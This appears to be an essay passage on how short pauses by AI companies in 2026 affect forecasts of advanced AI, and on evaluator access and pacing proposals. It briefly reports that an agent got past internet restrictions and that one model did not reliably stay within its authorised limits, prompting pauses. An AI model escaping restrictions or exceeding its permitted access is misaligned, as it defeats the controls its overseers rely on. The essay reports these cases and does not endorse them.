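AI companies have already slowed down several times. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September, after an agent got past internet restrictions, OpenAI paused further training and testing of its most capable models. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably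 stayed within its authorised limits.

These pauses were short compared with the periods most forecasts cover. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November. A few weeks' delay at one company would hardly affect a forecast of 2030, but it could matter a great deal to a forecast of the end of 2027. If a SAR would otherwise arrive in September and a TED-AI in mid-December, a three-week pause in between would push the TED-AI into 2028.

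The promises companies have made so far may not slow them. In September, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Evaluators can warn that progress is becoming dangerous, but someone still has to decide to stop. OpenAI has proposed using its models' loss on unseen text as a common measure for setting a pace, but companies would first have to agree on a limit and how to enforce it.

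The effect of a pause also depends on what companies stop. If they stop releasing models but keep doing research, AI could automate that research almost as soon as it would without a pause, though it would get less practice with real clients. If they stop training models but keep buying chips and collecting records of people's work, they could make up some of the lost time afterwards.

A long pause would also make it harder to tell who had been right. Kokotajlo and Christiano both want AI companies to slow down, and their shortest forecasts apply only if the companies don't. If the companies do slow down and no TED-AI exists in January 2028, its absence won't show that the forecasts were too early or that AI had needed more practice in the world.
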